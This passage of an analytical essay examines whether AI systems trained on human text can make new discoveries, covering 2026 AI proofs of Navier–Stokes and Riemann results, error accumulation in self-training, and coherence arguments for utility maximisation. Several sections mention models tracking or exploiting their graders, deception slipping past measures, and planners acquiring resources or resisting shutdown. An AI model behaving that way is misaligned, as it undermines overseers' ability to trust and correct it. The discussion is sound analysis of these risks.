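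Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. It wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, which suggests some grasp of inverses.

This fits Byrnes's prediction but is only a weak test of it. The models had a few examples instead of a textbook, and they were much smaller than the best current systems. Their training text was also full of errors from machine transcription. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on such text reaches only 30% of the performance of one trained on text transcribed by people, or about 70% after simple cleaning. Some later material had also leaked into the training text, since the model had information about Franklin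 Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations.

A cut-off date seems to limit what a model predicts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces a 7-billion-parameter model whose training text ends in that year, and finds that historical models assign lower probability to descriptions of events after their cut-off. A modern model showed little change across the same periods. This makes historical models suitable for testing discovery, but the finding does not show whether they can discover anything new.

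Changing the weights helps. For *talkie-1930-coder*, developers trained the 1930 model further on 100,000 records of AI agents working on software problems. It then solved about 20 of 446 real software problems per run, or 4.5%. The records contained far more code than a few examples in a prompt, so the comparison with the earlier test isn't fair. But the extra training was also imitation, and it gave the model at least some command of a skill that was unknown in 1930 and that people and other AI systems had already developed.

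*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) makes a closer comparison, using Gleam and MoonBit, two programming languages that are almost absent from models' training data. Further training on worked examples taught models these languages better than putting information in their context did, and training on raw code and documentation helped even more. This supports Byrnes's view that new knowledge is better stored in weights than in context. But it doesn't show that context can't work for a new field, and most concepts in a new programming language are familiar from older ones.

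Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, tested a much simpler idea, the number zero. They trained small language models on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, leaving out any with zero as a number or as the answer. The symbol 0 still appeared in answers such as 10. They tested the models on sums like 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0. None of the models learned to solve these, even when first trained on ordinary English, and two larger models with a billion parameters did no better.

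When Zeng and colleagues included 64 sums with zero in the training data, a model that had first learned English got over 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. A model that hadn't learned English needed about twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy. So the models could learn the concept fairly quickly, but someone who already understood it had to write the examples.

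The models were also worse at working out zero and nine than the digits in between. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a model can guess how a missing digit behaves from its neighbours on both sides, but at the ends of the range it has neighbours on only one side. That would be a problem for discovery, which often means going beyond the range of known cases. But the models had to answer without any working, and in every sum they trained on, 0 appeared only after another digit. A large model that can reason about what 3 − 3 should mean might do much better.

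The best evidence against Byrnes comes from *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), in which researchers trained a transformer entirely on sequences from artificial "languages". To predict well, the model had to infer the rules from the passage in front of it, because it could not rely on memorising one language. With its weights frozen, it then learned to predict real human language from context. When the researchers gave it numerals, it learned to count, compare quantities and add approximately.

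So training on prediction can produce a general ability to learn, and the learner's activations can handle material very unlike its training data. But approximate addition is much simpler than linear algebra, and the result is little evidence about whether such learning can build one new concept on another for years.

### Learning from its own work

Developers could keep updating a model's weights by letting it work on problems, choosing its best ideas, training it on those, and repeating. Some of the tools for this already exist. Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI released in February 2026, uses one network to turn a document directly into a small change to another network's weights. Byrnes was impressed but didn't count this as the kind of learning that matters, which has to create new knowledge as well as store it.

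A model that updates its own weights needs some way to decide which ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that if it trains on whatever seems right, it will sometimes train on a mistake, become more confident in it, and build on it in the next round. After enough rounds in the sealed box, the model would be worse than when it started. To avoid this, the system needs some kind of ground truth, which Byrnes says amounts to an objective. The longer the system runs, the more its behaviour comes from that objective rather than from the human text it began with.

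A similar worry about accumulating errors is familiar from research on copied behaviour. Suppose an imitator departs from its demonstrator with probability ε at each step of a task with T steps. One mistake may take it into a situation that the demonstrator never got into, where its training is no guide, and it may then go wrong at every remaining step. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that, if each step can cost at most 1, the total extra cost is at most

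$$\varepsilon T^2$$

If ε is 0.001 and the imitator never recovers from a mistake, it loses about 5 steps on average in a task of 100 steps, and about 19, nearly four times as many, in a task of 200.

Dylan Foster and colleagues showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this is often too pessimistic. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that the imitator's shortfall is, up to a constant, at most

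$$R \times \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here n is the number of complete demonstrations, R is the largest total reward the task can give, |Π| is the number of policies the imitator could have learned, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The length of the task, T, doesn't appear. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to length. If the task gives a single reward for success at the end, the shortfall doesn't depend on length. One reason is that longer demonstrations contain more examples, so the imitator makes fewer mistakes per step.

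The result holds only if the network can represent the demonstrator's policy and |Π| doesn't grow with the length of the task, as it would if the imitator had to learn a separate rule for every step. Under those conditions, small copying errors don't have to ruin long tasks. But the result also assumes a demonstrator for the whole task, and the AIs in Byrnes's box have nobody to copy once they get beyond what people know.

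Errors need not accumulate there either. A review can miss some of them, as long as it removes them faster than they spread. Suppose that in each round of training, every 10 mistakes in the model's knowledge lead to 5 new ones, and the review then removes some share of the total. If it removes 20%, the number of mistakes is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 each round, and after ten rounds there are about six times as many. If it removes 40%, the number is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 and shrinks. New mistakes will still arise from other sources, but if they do so at a steady rate, the total levels off.

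It is harder to say who should do the review. A model that checks its own work is likely to miss a mistake for the same reason it made it, so Byrnes is probably right that a closed system needs a standard independent of the model's own assessment. A proof checker provides one in mathematics, which may be one reason AI systems advanced so far in that field in 2026. In physics, experiments would provide one, though a virtual world can only supply the physics its programmers put in. Byrnes points out that people did mathematics for centuries without proof checkers, which suggests that human judgment was reliable enough to keep the subject on track. It is an open question whether a good enough imitator could acquire that judgment.

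Like FunSearch's scoring program, a proof checker that filters which theorems enter the training data doesn't obviously give the system a reason to acquire money or resist being switched off. Byrnes's argument is stronger when applied to choosing what to work on. There are infinitely many valid theorems, most of them worthless, so a system that runs for centuries needs some way to judge which are worth proving.

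Commenters also objected that human inventors pursue goals but are usually not ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and sees this as a sign that a safe design probably exists. But he attributes human decency to evolved social instincts, and says nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into an AI system. One commenter hoped that a model that starts with a good character could use its existing values to guide what it learns. Byrnes expected open-ended learning to dilute that character until little remained. The commenter replied that developers could keep training the character throughout, so that its share of the training never fell to zero. This seems a fair reply, but it assumes that developers are still there to do the training, and there are none in the sealed box.

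However, a standard of success may not be enough to produce the most novel results. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: could a model trained on text up to 1911 discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915? According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, the AI researcher Tom Zahavy thinks a language model could probably derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions. He doubts that it could come up with those assumptions, because that means inventing a kind of cause that nobody has yet described in words.

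A system that maximised its fit to the evidence might not have discovered general relativity either. Newton's theory of gravity agreed with nearly every observation available in 1911, apart from a small discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury, so the system would have gained little reward by improving on its predictions. Einstein was looking for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity. A developer could reward a system for that consistency, but only after recognising that a new theory should have it.

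## How far systems that began as imitators have come

Nobody can run Byrnes's sealed-box test, but in the autumn of 2026 AI systems that began as language models trained on human text solved some of the hardest problems mathematicians had set themselves. Their results bear on a forecast that systems built on imitation will reach human level before anyone builds a much stronger agent, and that they can then help people prepare for one.

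### The imitation-first view

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue that asking a predictive model for the right kind of text is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities out of language models. Silver and Sutton accept the human-level part of this claim but doubt the superhuman part.

A strict version of the forecast requires a pure imitator at human level, meaning a base model that does the work of competent professionals. A looser version requires only a system that got most of its ability from human data, even if reward training and search added more.

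The historical evidence supports the looser version. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than anyone without seeing a human game, but it could do nothing else. The first systems that could discuss almost any subject, write code and translate between languages had learned mainly by predicting human text. There is no clear example of the strict version, because the leading companies train their models on reward before releasing them.

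### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous rather than as a collection of molecules. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but he did not settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

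OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth outside force. A vortex spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations become enormous, and the hard part was making them cancel precisely enough to keep the outside force smooth.

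OpenAI used an internal model that it had begun training on August 28, 2026. The company started the first agents on September 1. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they worked in groups whose members could message one another. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it.

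The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on this problem and produced about 130 billion tokens, roughly as much text as a million books. That is an average of 270 messages and 13 million tokens for each of 10,000 agents. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost of the whole effort at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

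Unlike FunSearch, this search had no obvious way to score unfinished work. OpenAI says the Lean check came after the search, so the agents seem to have judged for themselves which unfinished arguments were promising. If so, they did much more of the selecting than FunSearch's language model did.

### What people contributed

OpenAI's staff chose the problems and divided them among the agents. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, while proving C or D would show that they can break down. The staff gave these two possibilities to separate groups of agents. C and D allow a smooth outside force, so the agents working on them did not have to come up with the idea of adding one.

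The staff also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and found that a singularity can form with no outside force. The result surprised the staff, who concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler result. During the effort they also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

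They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others. The group that succeeded received such help. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Dan Roberts compared the process to a bumblebee cross-pollinating.

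This work is closer to managing a research department than to doing the mathematics. A program could probably do some of it, such as passing ideas between groups, as happens in FunSearch. But people decided to drop the other problems after the Euler result, based on their judgment of where a discovery was likely.

OpenAI discloses little about how it trained the model. It gives the starting date and says that training was still under way and performance still improving, but it does not say how much of the training was imitation and how much used rewards. TechSpot describes the proof as part of a wider effort to train models on tasks with a clear pass or fail, but does not say how much such training contributed to this result.

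### How new was the method?

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems for about a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They used several AI models, including OpenAI's. On September 7, the night before OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof that the Euler equations can develop a singularity under a smooth force. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted the same method. Live Science reports that almost nobody else was using it.

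OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It thinks de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but can't rule this out. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Simon Willison (2026) asks whether people who partly solve a problem with a chatbot may be helping a later model solve it for someone else first.

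The dispute matters for credit and for how much the agents could do from published work alone. It matters less for how novel the result is, because the strategy came from two other people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years building singularities out of an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, explains that each new layer is a small correction that varies more rapidly than the ones before it. The earlier layers amplify it exponentially, while it barely affects them, until it dominates and the next layer can begin.

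By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used layers to produce a singularity in a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough force. The force for each layer was smooth, but adding the forces together made the total rough. The remaining step was to keep the total smooth, and Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams appear to have done this. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

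Whether or not Buckmaster's data influenced OpenAI's model, the Navier–Stokes proof extended a known strategy past an obstacle that had stopped its inventors. That is a major achievement, but closer to a new combination of ideas than to a new concept. OpenAI's Euler proof may be better evidence of originality, because Bubeck said its method was totally different from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, whereas Scientific American describes the Navier–Stokes method as similar to theirs.

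Some mathematicians regarded the outside force as a loophole, because they had imagined a fluid that breaks down on its own. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no force. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the proof's strategy as one of the expected ones. A computer builds an approximate solution that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument about the errors then shows that an exact solution exists nearby. Thomas Hou and Guo Luo had studied singularities in the Euler equations with computer simulations and error bounds in 2013, and similar techniques had since become the main way of attacking both the Euler and Navier-Stokes equations. The stronger theorem therefore came from carrying out a plan that people already had.

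### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Apart from some easily described exceptions, these points all lie within a vertical strip, and Riemann conjectured that they lie exactly on its centre line. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that the zeros in the strip stay at least some fixed distance from its edges.

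OpenAI announced an AI proof of the weaker statement on October 6. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to require new concepts, but it needed none, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques it partly relies on, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had toyed with many of the ingredients but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together.

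This is a clear case of the middle grade of novelty. It also shows that a problem's difficulty is a poor guide to what its solution requires. After generations of failed attempts, experts inferred that a concept was missing, but the solution combined concepts they already had. People could be making the same mistake about other problems they now say imitators can't solve.

The proof of the full hypothesis followed on November 20, when Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released 17 million lines of Lean code. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a wider family of functions. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude supplied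 key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations, and Alpöge wrote that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concludes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Tao explained in March 2026 why mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis. They were fairly sure that proving it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. The first would be a new concept, and the second would be a combination.

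At first nobody could tell which of these Claude and Alpöge had found. Keating thought the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to judge how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, said that people knew the proof was correct without knowing what it was. Tao's first impression was that it drew on the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of theorems and conjectures connecting number theory with other parts of mathematics.

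Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a version of only 76,000 lines, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then explained the basic argument in 15 steps. The argument connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions, which mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century. A central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. These requirements conflict, much as they do for a whole number that is a multiple of a million but smaller than a million, which can only be zero. Number theorists have long used contradictions of this kind.

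On Rubinstein's account, the proof seems to connect known subjects in a new way. That assessment could change as people read more of the proof, because its construction may turn out to be a new concept.

Some people deny that an unread proof is much of an intellectual advance. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao on the Riemann proof: "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people understanding they can share. These objections concern the result's value to mathematicians, and a proof can contain a new idea before anyone has learned it. If the idea also works on other problems, that is one sign that it is more than a trick for a single problem. On November 29 the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method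 to further zeta functions, taking three known theorems as given.

A person working without AI may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof with other mathematicians months earlier, and they are still working through it. If it is correct, the AI proof will be evidence of speed and breadth more than of access to ideas that people could not have had.

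### Why success doesn't identify the cause

The systems behind these proofs combined knowledge from human text, training on reward, and a great deal of search. They also built on published mathematics and had people to guide them. The achievement may not be divisible into separate shares for each of these factors.

Suppose again that reward training raises a model's chance of completing a 20-step proof from about 1 in 29 billion to 1 in 1,250. If the trained model can search by making 10,000 independent attempts, with a reliable checker to test them, it is almost certain to succeed. Without the search, its chance on a single attempt is 0.08%. With the search but no reward training, the chance is about 1 in 3 million. Without human text there would be no base model, and the chance would be practically zero. Removing any one of the three therefore makes it seem responsible for nearly all of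 the success.

A better test would give a large base model the same tools, guidance and 130 billion tokens, then compare its work with the reward-trained model's. No company has published such a comparison at this scale. The small-model experiments don't settle how much reward training adds. Even if a base model catches up with a reward-trained one after 256 attempts at a competition problem, it might never catch up on a proof of this length.

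The results refute the simple claim that a system that starts from human text can't exceed what people have done. They don't refute Byrnes's prediction about new concepts, because most of the proofs that people have understood so far use existing concepts. Byrnes would also attribute any progress far beyond human data to the training and search that make a model pursue outcomes. A supporter of the imitation-first view can reply that nearly every concept the agents used came from people, and both descriptions fit the same system.

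### Work without a proof checker

Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the Riemann proof by calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", a result that people had named in advance as a warning. Understanding AI considers this reading but also suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so a model might prove great theorems and still struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

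Tests of ordinary research work somewhat support the second reading. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

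On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. In the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI's staff had assigned different approaches to different groups and then collected the best insights, which compensates for some of these habits. Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A system with that bias would be a poor judge of which of its own ideas to learn from. Byrnes expects this weakness in a model that trains itself without an outside standard.

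Epoch's standard is demanding, and most people wouldn't meet it on most of these tasks either. Its results are therefore better evidence that the models fall short of good researchers than that they fall short of human level in general. But they still weaken the case that a solved Millennium problem proves imitation-based systems have reached human level in every area.

Choosing which research to do is harder to test, because there is often no agreed answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested it in *TASTE* by having models choose the better of two AI safety proposals and comparing their choices with experts' labels. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would match the experts on at least 55 of the 92 pairs about 4% of the time, and this was the best result from several models, so it is weak evidence of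 any ability. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that they had not improved, with scores close to chance or below it.

Research taste may be hard to learn from text, since papers report the projects researchers chose and seldom the ones they rejected. It is also hard to train with reward, because the consequences of choosing a research direction may take years to appear. The contrast with mathematics fits the idea that current systems do best on tasks with an external check for success, but a test of 92 pairs with disputed labels can't establish that by itself.

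### Help with safety before stronger agents

The imitation-first view offers practical hope if human-level systems can do useful safety research before more dangerous ones arrive. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents at Anthropic reduced all ten of the measurable failures they worked on in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

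People had already noticed each of those failures and decided how to measure it, so the agents could try a method, see whether the score improved and try again. A stronger agent may fail in ways that nobody has described, and choosing what to look for then depends on the judgment that TASTE tries to measure. Automated researchers could still help greatly by taking over the measurable problems, giving people more time for the rest. They could also overfit to a measure, lowering a deception score while some deception goes undetected.

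The same systems can speed up the development of their successors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. At that pace, researchers have half as much time to study each generation before the next.

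The estimate supports the claim that these systems can do valuable research, but it also implies that the hoped-for period of preparation will be shorter. Whether safety work keeps up depends partly on how much of the new research capacity developers devote to it, and partly on whether safety problems are as easy to specify as the tasks METR measured. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up too.

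## Whether the goal has to be an explicit utility function

The systems behind the mathematical results of 2026 all relied on some standard of success, such as a proof checker, a training reward or the agents' own judgment of which arguments looked promising. This supports the claim that discovery needs such a standard, so that a search can keep good ideas and drop bad ones. The system need not maximise a utility function over states of the world, though people who argue that novelty needs goals often make this much stronger claim. FunSearch had a scoring program, but no part of it preferred one state of the world to another.

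The stronger claim often rests on *coherence arguments*, which are meant to show that any sufficiently capable agent will behave as if it maximises expected utility. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents such theorems as one reason to expect agents to behave this way.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The best-known theorem dates from the 1940s and is the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives four conditions on an agent's preferences, which in words are:

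- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
- *Continuity.* If M ranks between L and N, there is some mixture of L and N that the agent likes exactly as much as M.
- *Independence.* Mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

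If an agent meets all four, there is a utility function U such that the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when

$$\sum_i p_i\,U(x_i) \ge \sum_i q_i\,U(x_i)$$

where p and q are the probabilities that L and M give to each outcome x. The converse is also true. The function is unique except for its scale, in the way that Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

Suppose an agent's best outcome is a proof this week and its worst is no proof at all. We can set their utilities at 1 and 0. If the agent is indifferent between a certain proof next year and an 80% chance of one this week, then a proof next year has utility 0.8. To satisfy the conditions, the agent must therefore prefer a 90% chance of a proof next year (expected utility 0.72) to a 70% chance of one this week (expected utility 0.70).

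The theorem shows that a certain kind of consistency is equivalent to maximising expected utility. It doesn't show that the agent calculates U or contains anything that corresponds to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire, or just a convenient way to represent preferences. The theorem also gives no reason why an agent would meet the four conditions. Coherence arguments are meant to supply that reason.

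### Losing money in a circle

Suppose an AI agent that rents computers prefers machine A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with C and $100. A trader offers B for C and $1, then A for B and $1, then C for A and $1. The agent accepts every offer and ends up with C and $97. After 33 rounds it has C and $1. No utility function fits these preferences, because A would need a higher utility than B, B a higher utility than C, and C a higher utility than A.

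Coherence arguments generalise from cases like this. According to these arguments, an agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse, by its own preferences, than another available to it. A very capable agent would avoid such strategies, so it would maximise expected utility.

*There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, objects that no theorem establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses or exploitation, and the arguments about those need further assumptions. Thornley concentrates on completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because someone who valued the two equally would prefer the egg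 with the dollar.

A trader might try to exploit the gap by swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, which would leave the person a dollar poorer. But someone who refuses anything worse than an option they have already turned down will keep the album, and doing so doesn't go against their preferences. Thornley argues that this policy defeats every such attempt, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead. So an agent can avoid losing money this way even if no utility function represents its preferences.

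### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah's objection applies even to agents that meet all four conditions. The outcomes in a utility function can be whole histories, including everything the agent did, instead of states of the world. Take any policy, let h be everything the system has observed and done so far, and define

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

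The policy earns the maximum at every step, so it maximises this function. A robot that twitches at random maximises a function that gives 1 to each twitch it makes, and even the agent that trades in circles maximises one that gives 1 to each of its trades.

Someone who knows only that a system maximises some utility function therefore can't predict anything about what it will do, including whether it will gather resources or resist being switched off. Those predictions assume the system values outcomes that resources would help bring about, and the twitching robot has no use for resources. Shah still thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents, but says the reasons have to come from facts about how people build AI.

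John Wentworth and David Lorell reply in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) that coherence does constrain behaviour once we specify what the utility function is about. Suppose only the final state has value, and the system can move from any state to any other at each step. Always staying put is then optimal only if every final state is equally good, because staying in state 1 when state 2 is available implies that state 1 is at least as good, and staying in state 2 implies the reverse. If earlier steps can also carry rewards, the result no longer holds, since every policy is optimal for some choice of rewards.

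This example involves no trader, so it answers the complaint that nobody will try to exploit a real AI system in this way. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence arguments apply when a system mostly pursues effects far in the future. But a program that waits for instructions also leaves everything as it is, and there is nothing wrong with it. The theorem describes how a system must act if it values final states, but not whether it will value them.

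### What training selects

The best reply to Shah is that training for hard tasks selects for simple goals about outcomes. When the score depends on the outcome, a strategy that goes round in circles wastes time and scores lower, so training makes it rarer. A system could in principle value circular histories for their own sake, but this kind of training would tend to remove that preference.

Simplicity has a similar effect. Shah's construction needs an entry for every history. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences of actions, far too many for a network to store. The goal "find a valid proof" is much shorter than such a list, and it also applies to problems that weren't in training. A network could instead learn a set of general habits, which would also be much more compact than the list and good enough for many tasks. But the harder and more varied the tasks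 are, the more often habits will fail where a goal would still give guidance.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah, arguing that coherence creates a pressure towards goals. For example, a partly goal-directed agent might get rid of habits that interfere with its goals.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesises that training on outcomes favours models that track their grader, because doing so reliably earns reward under almost any reward function. The paper cites earlier work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), who found that OpenAI's o3 model reasoned more about its grader as a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run progressed. Training may therefore select something simple that applies across many tasks but is not necessarily the outcome the developers intended.

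People sometimes conclude too much from the reply, which supports only the claim that training on outcomes favours goals about whatever the training scored, over the period it covered. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes discusses the stronger expectation that superintelligence will by default be a *pure* consequentialist, with preferences only about future outcomes, and traces many of Yudkowsky's other views to it. A commenter doubted that Yudkowsky holds this view and suggested that he might accept an impure version. An impure consequentialist could also have preferences about its own conduct, such as an aversion to lying that doesn't depend on the consequences. Training for results doesn't obviously rule this out, as long as honest methods score well.

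### Standards for a task and goals for the world

Four systems show how much standards of success can differ.

| System | What gets a score | Span of time | Can anything outside the task raise the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Each step of a proof, for whether it follows from the rules | One proof | No, unless the checker has a bug |
| Chess engine | Positions, for how likely they are to lead to a win | The rest of one game | Not in any way the engine considers |
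| Reward-trained language model | Answers or finished tasks, during training | One answer or task | Yes, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grader |
| Planner with a written utility function over the world | Forecasts of how the world will turn out | As far ahead as the function counts | Yes, by almost any means that helps |

A *task-bound standard* depends only on what happens within a task, while a *goal over the world* depends on how the world turns out, however that comes about. The validity of a proof is a task-bound standard, but having as many valid proofs as possible by 2100 is a goal over the world, even if the same checker counts the proofs. A planner with that goal would get more proofs by acquiring more computers, and fewer if somebody switched it off.

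A system can have an explicit standard without having a goal about the wider world. Programmers wrote the function that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue used to evaluate positions, and Deep Blue searched for moves that scored well on it. More memory would have improved its play, but it could choose only among legal chess moves, so it had no way to get more. A reward-trained language model has no written utility function, but if it can run code and send messages, it can do many things outside its task. Safety therefore depends more on what a goal covers and which actions are available than on whether anyone wrote the goal down.

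A standard that applies only within a task can still have effects outside it. A chess program that learns from its own games might use so much memory that the operating system shuts down other programs. With the extra memory, it would search further and win more often, so training would reinforce the way of searching that caused the shutdown. The program would be interfering with the rest of the computer without representing it.

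### Written and learned values

Writing a utility function over the world is very hard. Suppose a developer wants a system to maximise the number of paperclips. If the function takes camera images as its input, the score falls whenever the camera points away from the paperclips, so the system does best by keeping the camera on the paperclips it has instead of making more. Changing the camera might also break the function. The function could instead count the paperclips in the system's internal model of the world. But the developer would then have to know in advance how a system more intelligent than any person will represent a paperclip, and the function could stop working when the system revises its concepts.

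Games like chess avoid this problem because their rules define every position and determine who wins. For most other goals, some AI safety researchers expect that general AI systems will have to learn their utility functions from examples. Such a system would contain a function

$$u_\theta(x)$$

whose parameters θ come from training, instead of a fixed function that somebody wrote. AlphaGo's value network was a simple case of a learned evaluation, though the rules of Go could always correct it.

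Developers could correct a learned function by giving it new examples, but the function could also drift as the system gained experience. A planner would tend to find the bad plans that the function overrates, much as a search finds wrong answers that a faulty verifier accepts. Optimists about learned values think this offers some protection, because a planner that optimises its function too hard will be following noise, and its actions may become incoherent before they become catastrophic. I don't find this very reassuring, because a plan that the function should have rated badly can still work exactly as intended.

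Limited computing power is another reason to doubt that real systems will match the textbook model. As *Math for AI safety* points out, that model assumes that an agent can update its beliefs perfectly and find the best of exponentially many possible futures. The survey also describes an alternative in which an agent predicts its observations and chooses a policy using a *goal distribution*, which specifies the observations it should try to bring about. This version has no separate utility function, but the goal distribution serves much the same purpose. So a system can pursue outcomes without an explicit utility function, and developers may not find its goals written anywhere in the code. According to the survey, a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

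### Gwern on tools and agents

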